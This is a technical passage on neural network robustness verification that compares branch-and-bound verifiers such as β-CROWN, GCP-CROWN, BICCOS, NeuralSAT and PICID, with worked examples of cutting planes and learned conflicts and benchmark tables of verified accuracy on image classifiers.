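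| Network | Attack limit | Verified, β-CROWN | Mean time | Verified, clipping with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Adv | 50.0% | 45.5% | 5.26 s | 48.5% |
| A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 46.5% | 1.25 s | 48.5% |
| A-Mix | 53.0% | 42.0% | 4.00 s | 48.0% |
| A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 51.0% | 1.05 s | 56.5% |
| B-Adv | 65.0% | 47.0% | 8.25 s | 51.5% |
| B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 55.0% | 2.91 s | 60.5% |

In every pair, the version whose name ends in 4 took about a third or a quarter as long as the other and left fewer images undecided. In the first pair, β-CROWN also needed six times as many subproblems for one network as for the other. The number of ReLUs, the radius and the verifier are the same, so the weights must account for the difference.

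Training can aim for this directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty to the training loss for each hidden neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one. The penalty is about 1 for bounds of −2 and 2 and about −0.96 for bounds of 0.5 and 2, so training lowers it by moving both bounds to the same side of zero. The penalty is steepest at l·u = −1 and almost flat for very wide bounds, so it mainly pushes neurons that are already fairly close to stable. Training the weights to be sparse alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and adding the stability penalty then made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

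Making ReLUs stable restricts the network, because a ReLU that is stable on a region does not bend the function there. If every neuron were stable on the box around each training image, the network would be linear on each box, though the linear function could differ between boxes. Stability therefore leaves the network less freedom where neighbouring images belong to different classes.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Xiao and colleagues' network classified about 61% of unperturbed images correctly and was provably robust on about 46%. Larger networks with ordinary training exceed 90% accuracy on unperturbed images. The penalty does not explain the whole gap, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy and the network was small.

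Certified training computes proven bounds on the network's outputs during training and minimises the loss at the worst point they allow. Looser bounds raise the loss, so the weights move toward values that keep the bounds tight, which also stabilises neurons. According to Wang and colleagues, these methods typically use incomplete verifiers that need little compute, and networks trained this way were traditionally the only ones with reasonable verified accuracy. Branch-and-bound extended useful results to networks trained without verification in mind.

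A network trained for provable robustness can tolerate a larger radius, which partly offsets the gain. Bunel and colleagues tested two such networks for handwritten digits, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced version with 1,226. The larger network was more robust, so they used radii of 0.14 to 0.175 for it and 0.11 to 0.14 for the smaller one. If they had used the same radii for both, the larger network might have looked easier to verify.

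### What benchmark selection hides

The choice of networks, images and radii for a benchmark helps determine the size of the trees. Bunel and colleagues built their reduced network because a linear program took more than two seconds on the full version. Fewer than 1,800 could therefore be solved within the one-hour limit, which made it hard to compare splitting rules. On the reduced network, a linear program took 0.17 seconds, so about 21,000 could be solved in the same time. Results from the reduced network therefore show how the splitting rules behave with many more linear programs than larger networks allowed at the time.

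The choice of radius matters just as much. One of their data sets takes its properties from a binary search for the largest region on which a network's prediction stays the same. Many of these properties are extremely close to the boundary between true and false, where the margin is small and the tree tends to be large. A benchmark at one fixed radius, such as the six networks at 2/255, mixes images with large and small margins, and its verified share is little help in predicting results at twice the radius.

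The choice of images also affects the percentages. Wang and colleagues do not run their verifier on images that the network misclassifies or that an attack defeats. In the residual benchmarks, the ceilings include all 72 cifar10-resnet instances but exclude 32 of the 200 in cifar100 and 43 of the 200 in tinyimagenet. Zhou and colleagues verify 72% of all tinyimagenet instances, which is 92% of those under the ceiling.

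Size is the most consistent restriction. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that all branch-and-bound verifiers were limited to relatively small models, far from the scale of ImageNet networks. The Tiny ImageNet networks in later benchmarks are larger than theirs, but the images are much smaller than ImageNet's full-size photographs.

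## Cutting planes that link several neurons

A split corrects the relaxation error of one neuron on one path of the search tree, and other paths may have to repeat the same correction. A verifier can also tighten the relaxation by adding inequalities that involve several neurons. Since these inequalities hold for every input in the region, they strengthen all subproblems without creating new ones.

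### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex region for one ReLU, but a network of triangles can still be loose because each triangle constrains only its own neuron. In the running example, the relaxed sum h1 + h2 reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The point (1, 1.5) on a triangle's upper edge is a mixture of the edge's two ends, with weight 3/4 on (2, 2) and 1/4 on (−2, 0). If both neurons are at this point, z1 and z2 must both equal 2 in at least half of the mixture, which requires x1 = 2. No input in the box has that value, but neither triangle excludes the combination z1 = z2 = 2.

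Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it applies to every method that relaxes each nonlinearity separately. It also applies to the Lagrangian dual of the exact verification problem, because for ReLU networks the best bound from that dual equals the optimum of the linear program with triangles. Better multipliers or a faster solver can therefore tighten the bound only up to this limit.

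The gap depends on how the network was trained. On a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against attacks, an attack at radius 0.1 raised the test error to 15.9%. The best triangle relaxation proved an upper bound of 61.6% on the error, and a mixed integer solver limited to one hour per problem lowered that bound to 34.4%. On a network of the same size trained to make the relaxation tight, the triangle relaxation proved a bound of 17.2%, and the exact worst-case error was 14.5%.

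*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes two ways past the barrier. A verifier can relax several neurons jointly, or relax one neuron together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

### A valid inequality for two neurons

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. It may involve pre-activations z, post-activations h and phase indicators δ from any layer. It is valid if it removes no point at which every δ is 0 or 1 and matches its neuron's phase.

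In the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is a cut because it holds for the real network everywhere on the box but excludes the relaxed point with h1 = h2 = 1.5. With the cut, z3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5 is at most −0.5, so neuron 3 is inactive, f = 0.3 on the whole box, and the proof needs no split.

A stronger cut also exists:

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Adding the two triangle bounds gives the same right-hand side with 2 in place of 1. We can check the cut over the possible pairs (z1, z2), which form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 divide the diamond into four pieces, and both ReLUs are linear on each piece. The cut therefore holds everywhere on a piece if it holds at the piece's corners, so we need to test only the four outer corners and the origin. The two sides are equal at the outer corners, and at the origin the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 1.

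A cut excludes no input, so it stays valid in every child subproblem. It also doesn't require a second subproblem, whereas a split constraint such as z1 ≥ 0 does, to cover the inputs for which it is false.

The difference is largest for the family of networks on which a verifier using only triangles and splits needs 3ⁿ leaves. Adding h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for each copy gives f ≥ 2n + m − 2n = m, which proves the property at the root. With ten copies, ten inequalities replace 59,049 leaves. The verifier still has to find the right inequalities, and in a trained network it is much harder to identify which neurons to link.

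### Tightening one neuron through its inputs

The alternative to joint cuts also works in the running example. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron when the weighted sum and the limits on each of its inputs are included. The triangle uses only the range of z1 = x1 + x2. Knowing that x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1] gives two upper limits on h1:

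h1 ≤ x1 + 1
h1 ≤ x2 + 1

The average of the limits h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1 is the upper edge of neuron 1's triangle, so the two limits together are tighter than that edge. The corresponding limits for neuron 2 are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which bounds the two neurons jointly, although each inequality in the sum involves only one ReLU.

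The joint cut is still stronger at other inputs:

| Input (x1, x2) | Real h1 + h2 | Limit from triangles | Limit from tightened single neurons | Limit from joint cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither approach is always tighter than the other. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* notes this and cites evidence that joint constraints work better in practice.

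The tightened single-neuron inequalities can make the search tree much smaller. On the Base network, a verifier that uses them averaged 12,005 branches, while the Lagrangian decomposition method with the same splitting rule averaged 195,480. These counts include unfinished runs, so they do not give an exact ratio of tree sizes.

### Cuts on phase indicators

The proof with h1 + h2 ≤ 2 assumed that the verifier recomputes the bounds of neuron 3. If it keeps the old range [−2.5, 0.5], the bound on f is only about −0.033, the same value as splitting neurons 1 and 2 gave with fixed bounds. The cut then removes most of the error, but not enough for a proof.

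A cut on δ3 removes the rest. With l = −2.5, the integer encoding contains the constraint h3 ≤ z3 + 2.5(1 − δ3). Since h3 ≥ 0 and z3 ≤ −0.5, it follows that

δ3 ≤ 0.8.

Linear programming cannot tighten the bound δ3 ≤ 0.8 because it allows δ3 to take any value between 0 and 1. But in a real network δ3 is 0 or 1, so we can round 0.8 down to get δ3 ≤ 0. The encoding also requires h3 ≤ 0.5·δ3, so h3 = 0 and f ≥ 0.3, even with the old bounds.

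Many classical cuts for mixed integer programs depend on this kind of rounding. The usual triangle relaxation eliminates δ and leaves only z and h, so ordinary bound propagation cannot include these cuts.

### GCP-CROWN's backward pass

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended β-CROWN to arbitrary cuts. Its method, GCP-CROWN, keeps the indicators in the linear program and derives a propagation rule from the program's dual.

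Write each cut as

p·z + g·h + q·δ ≤ d,

where the coefficients can belong to neurons in any layer. As with split constraints, each cut gets a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the verifier adds λ(p·z + g·h + q·δ − d) to f.

For each neuron, let P, G and Q be the coefficients of z, h and δ in the sum of the cuts, each multiplied by its λ. The constant term starts as the sum of −λ·d over all cuts. At a layer whose post-activations have coefficients A, the backward pass takes four steps.

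1. Add the cuts' coefficients of h, so that each neuron has the coefficient a = A + G.
2. Replace a·h + Q·δ by a linear function of z that is never larger.
3. Add P to the coefficient of z.
4. Substitute the weighted sum for z, which leads to the previous layer.

Only the second step differs much from β-CROWN. For an active neuron, a·h becomes a·z, and for an inactive neuron, a·h disappears. In both cases δ is known, so Q·δ moves into the constant. For an unstable neuron with a ≥ 0, the rule uses the lower line h ≥ αz as before and replaces Q·δ with the smaller of 0 and Q.

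If a is negative, the verifier needs an upper limit on h, and the encoding has two: h ≤ u·δ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Give the second limit a weight π between 0 and |a|, and the first the remaining weight |a| − π. Then

a·h + Q·δ ≥ −π·z + l·π + (Q − u(|a| − π) − l·π)·δ.

The best choice makes the coefficient of δ zero, if this is possible with π in its allowed range:

π = (u|a| − Q)/(u − l).

If the formula gives a value outside the range, the verifier uses the nearer end. With Q = 0, π equals u|a|/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge multiplied by |a|, so the rule reduces to CROWN's. (The theorem in the paper has a plus sign in front of Q, but the lemma behind it gives a minus sign, as here.)

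In the example with the cut δ3 ≤ 0, a is −1 and Q is λ. The weight is π = (0.5 − λ)/3 for λ up to 0.5, so

f ≥ 0.3 − (0.5 − λ)(z3 + 2.5)/3.

In the relaxed network, z3 + 2.5 = h1 + h2 is at most 3, so the bound is −0.2 + λ. It reaches zero at λ = 0.2, which completes the proof, and rises to 0.3 at λ = 0.5.

β-CROWN is the special case in which the only added constraints are z ≤ 0 or −z ≤ 0 for split neurons. GCP-CROWN tunes its multipliers and slopes in the same way. However, the best values need not reach the optimum of the linear program with cuts, because the formula for π considers each neuron alone and ignores the effect on earlier layers.

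### Cuts from a mixed integer solver

GCP-CROWN can use any valid cut, and Zhang and colleagues get theirs from cplex, a commercial mixed integer solver. They encode the verification problem with one indicator for each unstable neuron and switch off all branching in cplex, so that it only looks for cuts. They do not use Gurobi because it cannot export its cuts.

The solver runs on the CPU while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU. In every round, the verifier collects any new cuts and adds them to its bound calculations. Until the first cuts arrive, the verifier behaves like β-CROWN. All cuts are derived from the root problem, so they are valid in every subproblem.

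Because the cuts improve over time, Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the search. When more subproblems are open than fit into one batch, the verifier starts with those whose bounds are closest to a proof, since these often need few cuts or none. If it split the worst subproblems first, the number of open subproblems would grow quickly before strong cuts were available.

On the oval21 benchmark, which uses the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep, fast propagation left 39 properties open. For these, the solver produced an average of 1,683 cuts per property, and at least 318 for each. Of the 65,647 cuts, more than 99% linked several layers, and all contained at least one phase indicator.

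Without splitting, the cuts raised the average bound from −2.54 to −2.03, only a fifth of the distance to zero, and proved four of the 39 properties. The verifier still needed splits for most properties, but the cuts tighten the bound in every subproblem, and a small improvement in each bound can remove many levels from the search tree.

### Branch counts and verified accuracy

The paper's own comparison uses the same properties and time limit as the earlier β-CROWN experiments on Base, Wide and Deep. Both verifiers use filtered smart branching. The last column gives results for Gurobi solving the integer program on its own, with intermediate bounds from optimised propagation. Each cell gives the mean number of branches, the mean time and the share of timeouts.

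| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018; 118 s; 3% | 2,581; 4.1 s; 0% | 8,523; 336 s; 3% |
| Wide | 116,913; 78 s; 2% | 2,095; 3.0 s; 0% | 2,030; 204 s; 0% |
| Deep | 41; 5.7 s; 0% | 111; 3.9 s; 0% | 1,364; 77 s; 0% |

GCP-CROWN's mean branch count is 81 times lower than β-CROWN's on Base and 56 times lower on Wide, but unfinished runs inflate β-CROWN's means. On the Base properties that β-CROWN finished, a rough estimate of its mean is 19,000 branches. GCP-CROWN's mean is about seven times lower than that, even though it includes the three hardest properties. On Deep, where β-CROWN's trees were already tiny, the cuts did not reduce the branch count.

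Gurobi needed about as many branches as GCP-CROWN on Wide but took 68 times as long. Strong cuts can keep the search tree small even in a general-purpose solver, but such a solver computes each bound slowly.

Zhou and colleagues remeasured both methods in 2025 on the same hardware, using the three pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differ in their training. Times are averages over the verified images.

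| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | Attack limit | Time, β-CROWN | Time, GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 5.26 s | 4.81 s |
| A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 1.25 s | 2.64 s |
| A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 53.0% | 4.00 s | 10.49 s |
| A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 1.05 s | 5.94 s |
| B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 65.0% | 8.25 s | 12.16 s |
| B-Adv-4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 2.91 s | 7.01 s |

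The largest gain was 11 more images out of 200, on A-Mix. On the four A networks, the cuts settled between half and two thirds of the images that β-CROWN left undecided. On the larger B networks, they settled 14% and 41% of such images. The times are longer partly because the additional images are harder than average.

Combining cuts with clipping also raised the verified share from 49.5% to 51.5% on B-Adv and from 83.3% to 90% on the oval22 benchmark.

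The solver becomes the bottleneck as networks grow, because it finds cuts by solving linear programs over the whole relaxed network on the CPU. In the 2022 experiments, Gurobi alone verified 27% of the images on B-Adv in up to ten minutes each, while β-CROWN verified 46.5%. If the first linear program takes most of the available time, useful cuts arrive late or not at all, and the verifier runs as plain β-CROWN.

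Zhou and colleagues report results with BICCOS, but not with solver cuts, on the residual benchmarks cifar100 and tinyimagenet. BICCOS derives its cuts from finished branches, so it does not depend on a solver for them.

### Joint constraints inside phase splitting

MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, takes its constraints from PRIMA, an earlier method that relaxes small groups of neurons in the same layer. In the two-neuron example, the verifier bounds combinations such as z1 + z2 as well as each neuron alone, which confines the pair to the diamond instead of the full square. The ReLUs are linear within each combination of phases, so the verifier treats each one separately and then looks for inequalities that hold for all of them. The groups have to be small because k neurons have up to 2ᵏ phase combinations.

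The resulting constraints involve z and h but not δ. During the backward pass, MN-BaB adds them with their own multipliers before it replaces the ReLUs with linear bounds, and it adds the split constraints afterwards. This is the special case of GCP-CROWN's rule where Q is zero and each cut involves neurons from only one layer.

The multipliers also help choose the next split. A large multiplier means the bound depends strongly on that constraint. MN-BaB scores each neuron by adding up the sizes of its coefficients in the constraints, each weighted by that constraint's multiplier. It then divides the score by an estimate of the computation the split would require, since splitting some layers makes the next bounds much slower to compute than splitting others.

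The experiments with and without joint constraints used 100 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same residual architecture, but B was trained with stronger regularisation. The rows with splits use BaBSR.

| Network | Splits | Joint constraints | Verified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | no | no | 30% | 0.4 s |
| ResNet6-A | no | yes | 39% | 13.2 s |
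| ResNet6-A | yes | no | 42% | 247.1 s |
| ResNet6-A | yes | yes | 47% | 212.8 s |
| ResNet6-B | no | no | 58% | 0.7 s |
| ResNet6-B | no | yes | 61% | 4.1 s |
| ResNet6-B | yes | no | 61% | 78.3 s |
| ResNet6-B | yes | yes | 63% | 65.5 s |

Before any splitting, the joint constraints make the calculation 33 times slower on ResNet6-A and six times slower on ResNet6-B. But on properties that require splitting, the search needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer subproblems to prove the same bound. The average time falls by only about 15%, mainly because images that reach the time limit dominate the average.

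With its own splitting rule and the adjustment for computation, MN-BaB verified 55% of the images on ResNet6-A, compared with 52% for β-CROWN. On ResNet8-A, a deeper residual network, MN-BaB verified 23% and β-CROWN 18%. Both verified 67% on ResNet6-B. The differences are at most five images per network.

The extra computation does not always improve results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on A-Mix, MN-BaB verified 35% of the images with a ten-minute limit, while β-CROWN verified 41.5% and GCP-CROWN 47.5%. MN-BaB's constraints are tighter than the triangle relaxation, but they leave out links between layers, and the extra multipliers make every bound slower to compute.

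### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) limits this extra work by relaxing only a few neurons jointly. It adapts a rule for choosing splits to score neurons by how much their individual relaxations loosen the bound. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.

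For each group, the method fixes the left-hand sides of several inequalities in advance, then looks for the smallest valid right-hand sides. Each left-hand side is a sum of the differences between each neuron's output and one of its relaxation lines, with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. Two neurons give four such combinations for each choice of line, three give 20 and four would give 72. To find a right-hand side, the method bounds the expression in every combination of phases and keeps the weakest bound. The rest of the proof can then use the resulting inequality without repeating this small case distinction.

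Marabou does this only before the first split, because repeating it in every subproblem would take too long. The tests covered 344 robustness queries on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with its usual bounds, 301 with joint constraints for a few neurons and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. On one network with eight layers of 100 LeakyReLU neurons, which have a small slope instead of zero on their inactive side, the counts were 33, 98 and 0 out of 100.

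Many easy queries became slower, because Marabou could solve them in less time than it took to generate the extra inequalities. The tests covered several activation functions besides ReLU and compared only versions of Marabou on dual-core machines. The results support choosing neurons selectively, but do not show how the method compares with GCP-CROWN or other verifiers that run on GPUs.

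## Conflicts learned from finished branches

When a verifier closes a subproblem, it has shown that no counterexample has that subproblem's combination of ReLU phases. Ordinary branch-and-bound uses this result only to discard the subproblem. A verifier can also store the combination as a conflict and use it as a cut elsewhere in the search tree. Finding cuts this way does not require a mixed integer solver.

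### A conflict as a clause and as an inequality

Suppose a verifier has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. Every counterexample must then satisfy the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". A clause is a list of simple statements, called literals, at least one of which must be true.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn such clauses into linear inequalities. Their method is BICCOS, which the benchmark results above already included. Let A be the set of neurons that the splits made active and I the set they made inactive. The number of neurons that match the proved combination is

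(sum of δ over A) + (sum of 1 − δ over I).

If every neuron matches, this number is |A| + |I|. Since each δ is 0 or 1, any other combination gives at most |A| + |I| − 1. Subtracting |I| from both sides leaves

(sum of δ over A) − (sum of δ over I) ≤ |A| − 1.

In the case of neurons 1 and 3, A is empty and the inequality becomes δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

Unlike the cuts in the previous section, a conflict can exclude inputs that the real network accepts, as long as those inputs are not counterexamples. In the one-input network used earlier, the true minimum is 0.1. Once the verifier has proved every leaf except the one with both neurons active, the conflicts exclude everything else, and the bound over the remaining inputs is 0.6. This is not a valid lower bound on the network's minimum, but the proof is still sound because f is at least zero on all the excluded inputs.

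### Forcing phases and tightening bounds

A conflict can fix a neuron's phase, so the verifier doesn't have to split on that neuron. In a subproblem where neuron 1 is inactive, δ1 is 0, so δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1 forces neuron 3 to be active. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. Logical solvers call this inference unit propagation. If all the literals are false, the verifier can close the subproblem without computing a bound.

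A conflict can also tighten the bound of a subproblem in which none of its neurons has been split. Take the first layer of the running example with the output

f = 2.5 − (h1 + h2).

The triangle relaxation allows h1 + h2 = 3, so the bound is −0.5. If both neurons are active, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2, and the verifier can close that subproblem. The resulting conflict is δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. In the integer encoding each h is at most 2δ, so at the root

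h1 + h2 ≤ 2(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2,

and f is at least 0.5. One proved leaf settles the whole problem, including the three phase combinations that the verifier never examined.

BICCOS computes such bounds with GCP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN's original propagation rule did not handle cuts on a neuron that a later split had fixed, so Zhou, Brix and colleagues extended it to treat that neuron's δ as a constant. This lets all subproblems share one list of cuts.

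### Why a conflict needs shortening

A full-length conflict has no effect in the tree that produced it. The path to any other open subproblem separates from the path to the proved leaf at some split, where the two paths take opposite phases of the same neuron, so the clause is already true in that subproblem. In the case of neurons 1 and 3, every subproblem where neuron 1 is active satisfies δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

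The conflict becomes useful in its own tree if the verifier can remove neurons from it. In the last example, suppose the verifier closes the leaf where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. The full conflict is δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0. But making neuron 2 inactive alone gives a bound of 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the conflict to δ2 ≥ 1. This forces neuron 2 to be active on the other side of the tree, where neuron 1 is inactive.

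With U unstable neurons, a conflict on k of them rules out 2^(U−k) phase patterns, so each neuron removed from the conflict doubles that number. The shorter inequality is also at least as strong in the relaxation, because any relaxed point that satisfies it also satisfies the longer one. Adding an active neuron to a conflict raises the left side by at most 1 and the right side by exactly 1, while adding an inactive neuron never raises the left side and leaves the right side unchanged.

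To decide which neurons to remove, BICCOS records how much the lower bound rose when each split was added. It keeps every neuron whose split multiplier is positive, and drops the others if their recorded gain falls in the lower half. A zero multiplier shows only that the split did not matter at the current optimum, so the verifier recomputes the bound with the remaining splits. If the bound is still zero or more, the shorter conflict is valid. The algorithm can repeat this process, but the experiments used only one round, and only during the first 40 iterations of the search.

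Pairs of conflicts can also be combined. Adding δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 gives 2·δ1 ≤ 1, and since δ1 must be 0 or 1, it is 0.

When branches share learned conflicts, the order of the search matters even for true properties. β-CROWN shares nothing between branches, and its implementation slightly favors depth-first search because this uses memory more efficiently. BICCOS searches breadth-first because leaves close to the root have fewer splits and so give shorter conflicts.

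The other way to make a conflict useful is to apply it in a different tree. Before the main search, BICCOS grows several trees with different splits and applies the conflicts from each tree to all the others. In each of five rounds, it splits each of the 50 most promising subproblems in four alternative ways, producing 400 subproblems, two per split. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the conflicts from all the trees, and discards the other trees.

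### What BICCOS gained

Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested the components separately, on 200 instances per row. The "combined" column shows the default setting, which adds several trees, solver-generated cuts or both, depending on the size of the problem. All figures are percentages of instances verified.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | Conflicts | Conflicts, several trees | Combined | Ceiling |
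|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| cifar100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

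Shortened conflicts from a single tree account for most of the gain over β-CROWN. Adding more trees alone raised the B-Adv result from 52.0% to 52.5% and lowered the result by a point on two other rows. The paper credits multi-tree search with a significant boost and cites 54.5% on B-Adv, but that figure comes from the combined setting. The ablation has no version with full-length conflicts, so the case for shortening them rests on the argument above rather than on a measurement.

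The last two rows, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, matter most because the cplex solver supplied no cuts on either benchmark. Their networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, and on networks of this kind cplex could not solve its first linear program within 200 seconds. BICCOS verified 125 instances on cifar100 against 119 for β-CROWN, and 140 against 135 on tinyimagenet. In the later Clip-and-Verify experiments, β-CROWN verified the same numbers but BICCOS verified only 121 (60.5%) and 138 (69.0%), so its gain on these networks is between one and three percentage points.

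Learning conflicts had an uneven effect on tree size. On hard cifar100 instances, the average number of subproblems fell from 1,886 to 1,465 with conflicts, and to 892 with several trees. On tinyimagenet it stayed at about 900. On A-Mix-4 it rose from 1,566 to 26,609, most likely because the version with conflicts proved eight more images, which needed large trees. The verifier learned only 90 to 200 conflicts per instance on average.

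In a separate test, Zhou, Brix and colleagues gave the conflicts to a mixed integer solver to rule out fast GPU bounds as the explanation for the gains. With these conflicts as cuts, the solver was faster on all four benchmarks than Venus2, a verifier that generates its own cuts from dependencies between neurons. Producing the conflicts can take up a large share of a short time limit, since growing several trees takes 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the conflicts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard instances.

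### Verifiers that learn clauses

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers have learned from conflicts since the 1990s. When they reach a contradiction, they work out which earlier choices caused it, store that combination as a new clause, and jump back past choices that played no part.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built the verifier NeuralSAT on this scheme. Each neuron's phase becomes a Boolean variable, and bound propagation checks whether the phases chosen so far still allow a counterexample. Their worked example has x1 in [−1, 1], x2 in [−2, 2] and

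z1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1
z2 = x1 + x2 − 1
y = h2 − h1 − 1,

and the verifier has to prove y ≤ 0. (The neuron numbers here follow this report's convention.) The initial bound is y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 2 is inactive. The bound falls to −1, which closes this case, and NeuralSAT learns the clause "neuron 2 is active". Unit propagation now fixes neuron 2 as active. On the remaining inputs z1 is at least 0.5, so neuron 1 must be active too, and with both phases known no input gives y > 0. Neuron 1 was a consequence rather than a choice, so NeuralSAT traces the contradiction back to neuron 2 alone and learns "neuron 2 is inactive". The two clauses contradict each other, which completes the proof.

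On a problem this small, clause learning achieves no more than a single split would. On larger problems, NeuralSAT also restarts, which drops all its current choices but keeps the learned clauses. Conflicts from the old search tree can then prune the new one. Learning with restarts raised the number of verified problems by 53% on one difficult benchmark, and Duong and colleagues describe the interplay of the two as essential. Their prototype ranked second to α,β-CROWN on competition benchmarks.

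*PICID* extracts conflicts from proofs. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, and when Marabou finds a subproblem infeasible, PICID reads its certificate to see which bounds the contradiction used. Take inputs x1, x2 and x3 in [0, 1], with

z1 = x1 − x2
z2 = 2·x2 + x3
y = h2 − h1,

where the verifier has to show that y never falls to −2. For the case in which neuron 1 is active, the certificate combines the network's equations into

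x1 − 3·x2 − x3 + (h1 − z1) − (h2 − z2) + y = 0.

Under the assumed bounds, the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so no such input exists. Only the bound h1 − z1 ≤ 0 comes from a split, and the others hold everywhere, so the conflict contains only neuron 1. If the verifier had split neuron 2 earlier on the path, the same certificate would still work, and the conflict would still leave out neuron 2.

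Some bounds in a certificate come from earlier deductions instead of splits. PICID analyses the proofs of those deductions in the same way until only the original bounds and splits remain. The procedure ends because each deduction can rely only on earlier ones.

BICCOS and PICID shorten conflicts differently. BICCOS heuristically picks splits to drop, then has to compute a new bound to check that they were unnecessary. PICID gets a shorter conflict from a proof it already has, although another proof of the same subproblem might have used fewer splits. A second difference, noted by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, is that a SAT solver uses a clause only after choosing phases for its neurons, while an inequality can raise the bound before that. They leave translating clauses learned by SAT solvers into cuts to future work.

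### Lemmas from simulated splits

These conflicts all come from branches that the search has already finished, but a verifier can also look for conflicts deliberately. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* reports that simulating splits to choose the next neuron produces lemmas as a side effect, and that the method solved up to 57% more instances. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) simulate splits mainly to produce lemmas.

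Before the search starts, the procedure takes each unstable neuron in turn, fixes it in each of its two phases, and runs a quick bound calculation. If a phase turns out to be impossible, the neuron must have the other phase everywhere. If fixing a phase forces the phase of another neuron, the verifier has found a conflict between the fixed phase and the opposite phase of the other neuron.

In the running example, neuron 3 must be inactive if either neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive. These lemmas imply that if neuron 3 is active, so are neurons 1 and 2. A verifier that splits on neuron 3 first can therefore fix all three phases at once in the active branch, where f = 2.8 − 2·x1 is at least 0.8. The tree has three nodes instead of the seven it needed with fixed bounds, but the verifier must run six probes beforehand.

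Davis and Wu also use the lemmas to shorten conflicts from BICCOS and PICID. They remove any phase that the others already imply. A SAT solver then checks whether the remaining phases contradict the known lemmas and, if so, identifies the phases that cause the contradiction. If it finds no contradiction, the verifier adds the phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most during probing, and computes a bound after each. Once the subproblem closes, the phases added so far become the new conflict.

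The table shows the number of properties proved, with and without the lemmas:

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved, baseline | Proved, with lemmas | Timeouts, baseline | Timeouts, with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICID, collision avoidance | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| PICID, digits | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| PICID, text classification | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| BICCOS, A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| BICCOS, A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
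| BICCOS, B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
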